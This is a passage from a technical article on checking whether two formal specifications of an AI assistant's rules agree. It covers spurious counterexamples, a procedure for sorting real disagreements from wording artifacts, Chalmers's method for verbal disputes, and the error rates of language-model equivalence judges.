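Most of the overlap remained on HumanEval+, but it fell by more than two fifths on LiveCodeBench. The formula at the start of this section shows why a fall in overlap matters more when correct answers are rare. If each specification independently has a 20% chance of being correct, both are right 4% of the time and both are wrong 64% of the time. If 10.1% of the wrong pairs match, two specifications that agree are correct 38% of the time. If 5.7% match, they are correct 52% of the time.

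The different structures seem to help beyond the benefit of having two languages. When the languages were built from separate halves of the seeds, the share of correct specifications was 15% lower in relative terms. Still, the shared seeds limit the method. In most cases where it accepted a wrong specification, no seed had been correct.

### What should two authors share?

Roundtrip verification suits a large body of rules for which someone has already written a good vocabulary. It handles most rules, shows where translation goes wrong, and used about 40% as many tokens as contrapuntal languages in Dai and colleagues' tests. But it can't detect a misreading of the original, so someone still has to compare the first formula with the source. Contrapuntal languages seem more useful for a few important rules where a wrong specification would do more harm than none. They need inputs and outputs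 with fixed meanings, which a programming task supplies but a law or company policy often doesn't.

Two teams writing rules for the same AI system can borrow an idea from each method by sharing the basic terms that describe recorded events and defining everything else separately. In the message example, the system's log could record whether a recipient is outside the company, whether a message contains personal data or trade secrets, and whether somebody approved it. Each team would use these fields but write its own definition of "confidential". If one team includes personal data and the other doesn't, the search finds the difference without a mapping, because both definitions expand into the same fields. If the teams had first met to agree on what "confidential" means, they would have removed the difference before anyone could learn that they read the policy differently.

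This arrangement leaves the shared fields unchecked. If the log marks a contractor's private address as internal, both specifications will allow confidential messages to it. The teams can still misread the policy in the same way, as the students and the coding agents did with the radar specification. The students' similar answers about which parts were hardest suggest a partial remedy. Before seeing the other's work, each team can list the rules it found difficult. The policy's owner can then classify a few example messages for those rules, even where the two specifications agree.

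## Sorting counterexamples into artifacts and real disagreements

A divergence search finds situations where the specifications disagree, but it doesn't explain why. The solver's output looks the same whether a counterexample comes from wording or from authors who want different things, so someone has to sort the counterexamples. Engineers who verify hardware designs have long called false alarms "spurious counterexamples" and have long had a way of removing them.

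### Spurious counterexamples in model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach to check whether a property always holds. Large designs have too many states to explore, so engineers merge similar states and check the smaller model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate the risk with a traffic light in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

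Suppose a traffic light goes from green to yellow to red and back to green, and an engineer wants to check that it always turns red again. To make the model smaller, the engineer merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The smaller model allows a step between two states whenever the design allows a step between any of their members, so the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The model checker can then return a counterexample in which the light stays on "go" forever. This counterexample is spurious because the real light never does this.

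The paper's method tests each counterexample against the full design. If the design can't reproduce it, the program finds the merged state where the run fails, splits that state and checks again. In this example, splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the false alarm. Clarke and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Kurshan, tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches that two other model checkers could not verify. It found a subtle error after three rounds of splitting.

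Comparing specifications with too few bridge axioms resembles checking a model with merged states. Both searches include situations that can't occur, so they may find false counterexamples, but a search that finds none is reliable if the axioms it uses are true. Adding bridge axioms to remove false counterexamples is less safe than splitting merged states. When a program splits a state, it can check the full design, so it removes only behaviour that the design lacks. No full design determines what an author meant by "confidential", so a bridge axiom that removes a false counterexample can also remove a real one.

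### A procedure for sorting

The procedure below combines steps from several fields. The fourth step and the order are our own. The last step adapts the philosopher David Chalmers's method for disputes about words (*Verbal Disputes*, 2011).

| Step | What the result means | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the situation in each specification's own evaluator | if the verdicts match, the solver's model of the rules is wrong | SpotIt, and Clarke and colleagues |
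| 2. Ask whether the situation can occur | if not, a background axiom is missing | the work on Margrave and Cedar |
| 3. Compare each term's meaning and units in the two texts | if they don't match, a bridge axiom is wrong or missing | AWS's guide to ambiguous translations |
| 4. Repeat the search under each defensible mapping | if the difference comes and goes, it depends on what a term means | our own synthesis |
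| 5. Describe the situation without the disputed words and ask each author for a verdict | if the verdicts differ, the disagreement is substantive | Chalmers |

An evaluator is the program that applies a specification in practice. If no such program exists, a person can apply the written rules by hand. Replaying a counterexample takes little effort and catches some artifacts immediately, as it did for SpotIt. If one evaluator gives no verdict, for example because nobody has classified the message, it is best to record that as a separate outcome rather than as permission.

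Anyone who dismisses a situation as impossible should be able to name what prevents it. That it has never happened is not enough.

Terms are easiest to compare when the situation is written out in both vocabularies side by side, with definitions and units.

The two authors should give their verdicts separately. If they agree, at least one specification misstates what its author wanted. The difference is an artifact, but someone still has to correct the text, because the AI system will follow the text rather than the author's intention.

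### Robust and mapping-dependent differences

We call a mapping defensible if it fits the definitions in both specifications and every case that their authors have already classified. Often several mappings qualify. A difference is robust if the specifications give different verdicts on the same situation under every defensible mapping, and mapping-dependent if they do so under only some. We must describe the situation in terms that nobody disputes, such as what the message contains, because otherwise the situation would change with the mapping.

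Suppose the only disputed term is in A and has $k$ defensible definitions. Let $F_A^{(i)}$ be A's condition with the $i$-th definition in place of the term, and let $\Gamma$ include the bridge axioms that nobody disputes. Two queries then do the sorting:

$$\Gamma \wedge \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \left(F_A^{(i)} \oplus F_B\right) \qquad\qquad \Gamma \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \left(F_A^{(i)} \oplus F_B\right)$$

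If the left query returns UNSAT, the specifications are equivalent whichever definition is right. The right query returns SAT only if there is a robust difference. The left query is worth running even when an earlier search found no counterexamples, because that search may have used a mapping that equated terms too readily.

Whether a difference counts as robust or mapping-dependent depends on which definitions are on the list. Adding a definition can make a robust difference mapping-dependent, but it can't make a mapping-dependent difference robust. If the list leaves out a reasonable reading, a misunderstanding about a word can look like a conflict of aims. If it includes far-fetched readings, a real conflict can look like a misunderstanding. For example, if "disclose" could mean "not disclose", even a conflict between "must disclose" and "must not disclose" would count as mapping-dependent.

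### Sorting the message example

The search without a mapping returned 14 differences between specifications A and B. When all 14 are replayed, each rule gives the verdict that the solver predicted. In ten of them, the message has an approval but no sign-off, or a sign-off but no approval. If the company records both as one event, these ten cannot occur.

The other four depend on the word "confidential". The table shows the verdicts on an unapproved external message under three readings of A.

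| The message contains | "Confidential" means trade secrets | "Confidential" means personal data | "Confidential" covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| only personal data | only B forbids | both forbid | both forbid |
| only trade secrets | both forbid | only B forbids | both forbid |
| personal data and trade secrets | both forbid | both forbid | both forbid |
| neither | both allow | both allow | both allow |

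Two of the four remaining counterexamples, a non-confidential message with both kinds of data and a confidential message with neither, fit none of these readings. The other two are the differences in the table. Each appears under only one reading, so both are mapping-dependent and there is no robust difference. The 14 differences therefore reduce to asking A's author which kinds of data "confidential" covers.

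Two cases can be used to ask A's author this question without the word "confidential". In the first, the assistant is about to send an employee's home address to a customer, and nobody has approved the message. In the second, the message contains the formula for an unreleased product instead. If the author would block both, the third reading fits. If the author would block only one, that supports one of the narrower readings. If the author would allow both, "confidential" must mean something else in A, perhaps a label that someone puts on a document, and the list of readings needs another entry. The open question is still useful because the author might mention a kind of data that B leaves out, such as unpublished prices.

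If A's author would allow the home address, B's author should then judge the same case. If B's author would block it, the teams disagree about protecting personal data, and the mapping should not hide that disagreement.

If "covers both" were not a defensible reading, the specifications would differ under either of the other two. There would still be no robust difference, because those two readings produce differences in separate situations. The teams would know that their specifications are not equivalent without yet knowing which messages were affected.

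A small change to A creates a robust difference. Suppose A also allows any message to a recipient who has signed a nondisclosure agreement, while B has no such exception. If the assistant sends such a recipient a trade secret without approval, B forbids the message and A allows it under all three readings. Settling the meaning of "confidential" would not remove this difference, so the teams can discuss the exception straight away. B's author may have forgotten to include it.

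### Chalmers's method of elimination

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His first example is from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people accept this distinction, they no longer disagree.

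To test whether a dispute is only verbal, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that settling it either way would also settle the original. If they find such a sentence, and the new disagreement isn't about words, the original dispute was at least partly substantive. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they can remove that one too. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was verbal, unless it involves a term they cannot replace.

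When the parties have rival definitions, Chalmers gives each definition its own label. One philosopher may define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as being the ultimate source of one's choices. Calling these "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" lets them ask whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they disagree about that, their dispute is about more than a word. In the message example, "confidential₁" could cover personal data and trade secrets, and "confidential₂" only trade secrets. The counterexample under the narrow mapping is data that is confidential₁ but not confidential₂, so the teams can ask whether such data needs approval.

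Chalmers notes that a verbal dispute can still matter when a law or contract depends on the word. The same is true of specifications. Even after two teams learn that their disagreement is verbal, they have to change one of the texts or record how the terms correspond, or the next comparison will return the same counterexample.

The main objection to elimination is that some disagreements cannot be stated without certain words. If a language's only predicate were "tall", its speakers could not state a disagreement about someone's height after giving up that word, although the disagreement might be real. Moral terms cause this problem in English. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree on every nonmoral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. They can replace "right" with "ought", but if they give up all moral terms, they cannot state their disagreement, and anyone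 applying the method mechanically would classify it as verbal.

Chalmers accepts that these disputes can be substantive, but says they are rare. He calls them bedrock disputes because no more basic terms can express them. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without "car" or a related word, any remaining argument about whether it is a car is about the word. His candidates for bedrock terms include "ought", "conscious" and "exist". He offers no mechanical test for recognising them, so when two sides can't state their disagreement without the disputed term, someone has to judge whether the dispute was verbal or whether no more basic terms could express it. He also admits having no conclusive argument against critics who think no concepts are more basic than others, though they can still use the method.

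His reply seems sufficient for sorting counterexamples. Two authors may agree about everything in a message but disagree about whether it is "unfair" to the recipient, and they may have no simpler words for their disagreement. The last step of the procedure removes only the word "unfair", so they can still be asked whether the assistant may send the message. If their answers differ, they disagree about what the assistant may do, even if neither can explain why in other terms.

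Asking for verdicts can also reveal disagreements that asking for definitions would miss. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) examines conversations in which people only appear to agree. Participants confirmed 116 hidden disagreements from real meetings, and only 18.1% of these were about definitions. The share was 24.2% in the paper's own test set. Most of the others were about criteria, scope, presuppositions or procedure. Written policies may have a different mix, but a glossary alone would probably miss many disagreements.

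Language models are not yet a good substitute for asking. In the same paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 43.0% at detecting hidden disagreements when it answered multiple-choice questions about them directly. Having it look for ambiguous phrases first lowered the score to 39.9%.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Many researchers use a language model to judge whether two formalizations agree. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to translate requirements for service robots into queries for the model checker UPPAAL. Of 72 queries, 25 matched the reference exactly. A judge based on the same model accepted 31 more, which raised the measured accuracy from 34.7% to 77.8%.

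Some of these decisions are easy, such as treating "A and B" like "B and A". Others involve different modelling choices. One query can check that a robot reaches a place by testing its coordinates, while another tests whether its navigation action is complete. Tagliaferro and colleagues count these as equivalent, but they are equivalent only under the unstated bridge axiom that the action is complete exactly when the robot is at the place. A robot that passes through the place on its way elsewhere satisfies the first query but not the second.

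In a factory scenario, where such modelling choices were common, the judge accepted all 25 inexact matches that compiled. It accepted only six of 19 in the other two scenarios. Its instructions also allow minor variations in time limits, so it might accept a requirement to arrive within 60 seconds as equivalent to one that allows 65. Accepting either kind of difference risks false agreement, and the paper gives no error rate for the judge.

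*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measures this kind of error. The model gpt5.3-codex judged 527 specifications that it had written for programming problems. It accepted 49 of the 191 that concrete tests had rejected, about a quarter, and wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was wrong.

Smaller models can be much worse. Clark and Katz had Qwen2.5-7B judge 2,000 translations of long sentences, half of which contained a single deliberate error. It accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but caught only half the errors.

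*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix software with machine-checked proofs, reports that its equivalence judge "rarely refuses" a submission. The judge sees only submissions that have passed several other checks, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. The paper uses a stricter panel for specifications. Judges cast three independent ballots on five properties, and a specification passes only if a majority accepts all five. The judges can submit a trial implementation to the prover and test a claimed axiom against the real program.

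Testing axioms this way would also help when comparing specifications. A judge that considers two terms equivalent could write out the bridge axiom it relies on, and the specification writers could look for a counterexample. In the robot example, they would soon think of a robot that drives past.

### Explaining a difference

Other tools are meant to explain why two formulas differ. Vehlken and colleagues give students counterexamples and two kinds of explanation. A "blocker" is a feature of the student's formula that rules out equivalence with the instructor's, such as a missing term. A "bugfix" is a small change that makes the formulas equivalent, such as replacing "some" with "every" or reversing an implication.

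To test whether a term is necessary, the program looks for two situations that differ only in that term but get different verdicts from the instructor's formula. In the message example, if an unapproved external message contains no trade secrets, B forbids it when it contains personal data and allows it when it doesn't. A specification that has no way to refer to personal data therefore can't be equivalent to B.

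These methods explained 52% of the 98,315 non-equivalent pairs in the student data, and missing terms alone accounted for 26%. The terms need matching first, because without a mapping the program would also list *secret* and *signoff* as missing from A, even if A covers them under other names.

The larger risk is that the program treats the reference as correct. This is reasonable for an instructor's solution, but when neither specification is more authoritative, a "bugfix" that turns A into B could replace a correct rule with a wrong one. In that case, it would be better to run the program in both directions and present each change as a difference for the specification writers to decide on.

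### Accepting any licensed reading

FOL-Proof, the checker by Clark and Katz, allows for ambiguous sentences. "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one. A program derives the readings that an English grammar permits, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula if it is equivalent to any of them. The checker made no mistakes on the 2,000 long sentences that misled the language-model judge.

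FOL-Proof can accept a reading that is grammatically possible but that nobody intended. In two of the datasets, it accepted 52 language-model translations that disagreed with the reference. In 42 of these cases, the sentence had the form "As are not B", which normally means that no A is B, but FOL-Proof accepted the reading "not every A is B". For a rule such as "contractors are not approvers", the accepted formula would require only that at least one contractor is not an approver, so all the others could approve payments.

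Five of the other ten cases had the form "some A is not P", which FOL-Proof accepted as "no A is P". Clark and Katz consider the remaining five to be legitimate readings that the reference left out.

Specifications A and B could therefore both pass while giving different verdicts, because each matches a different reading of the same sentence. FOL-Proof's readings are more useful as a list of candidates for the fourth step of the procedure, after someone has removed those that no author would defend. The list may be incomplete because the program sometimes can't analyse a sentence. On one dataset, it abstained on 22% of the correct formulas.

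### Turning a difference into a question

A solver can also find a specific case to ask an author about. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests this on 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A model formalized each requirement five times. Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The formalizations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, and the solver returned that value as a counterexample.

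After the tool used such counterexamples to clarify the requirements, all five versions of every requirement agreed. But agreement doesn't show that the clarified text has the right limit at 200 mL/min, so someone who knows the machine has to confirm the change.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a program that finds a case where two candidate formalizations give opposite results, such as adding an empty value to a collection. A user then chooses between them by deciding whether the intended rule holds in that case. In the experiments, a program that already had the correct formalization stood in for the user, so the results don't show how often a person would answer wrongly. The method can also choose a wrong formalization after a correct answer, because one candidate always matches the answer, even if both are wrong about other cases.
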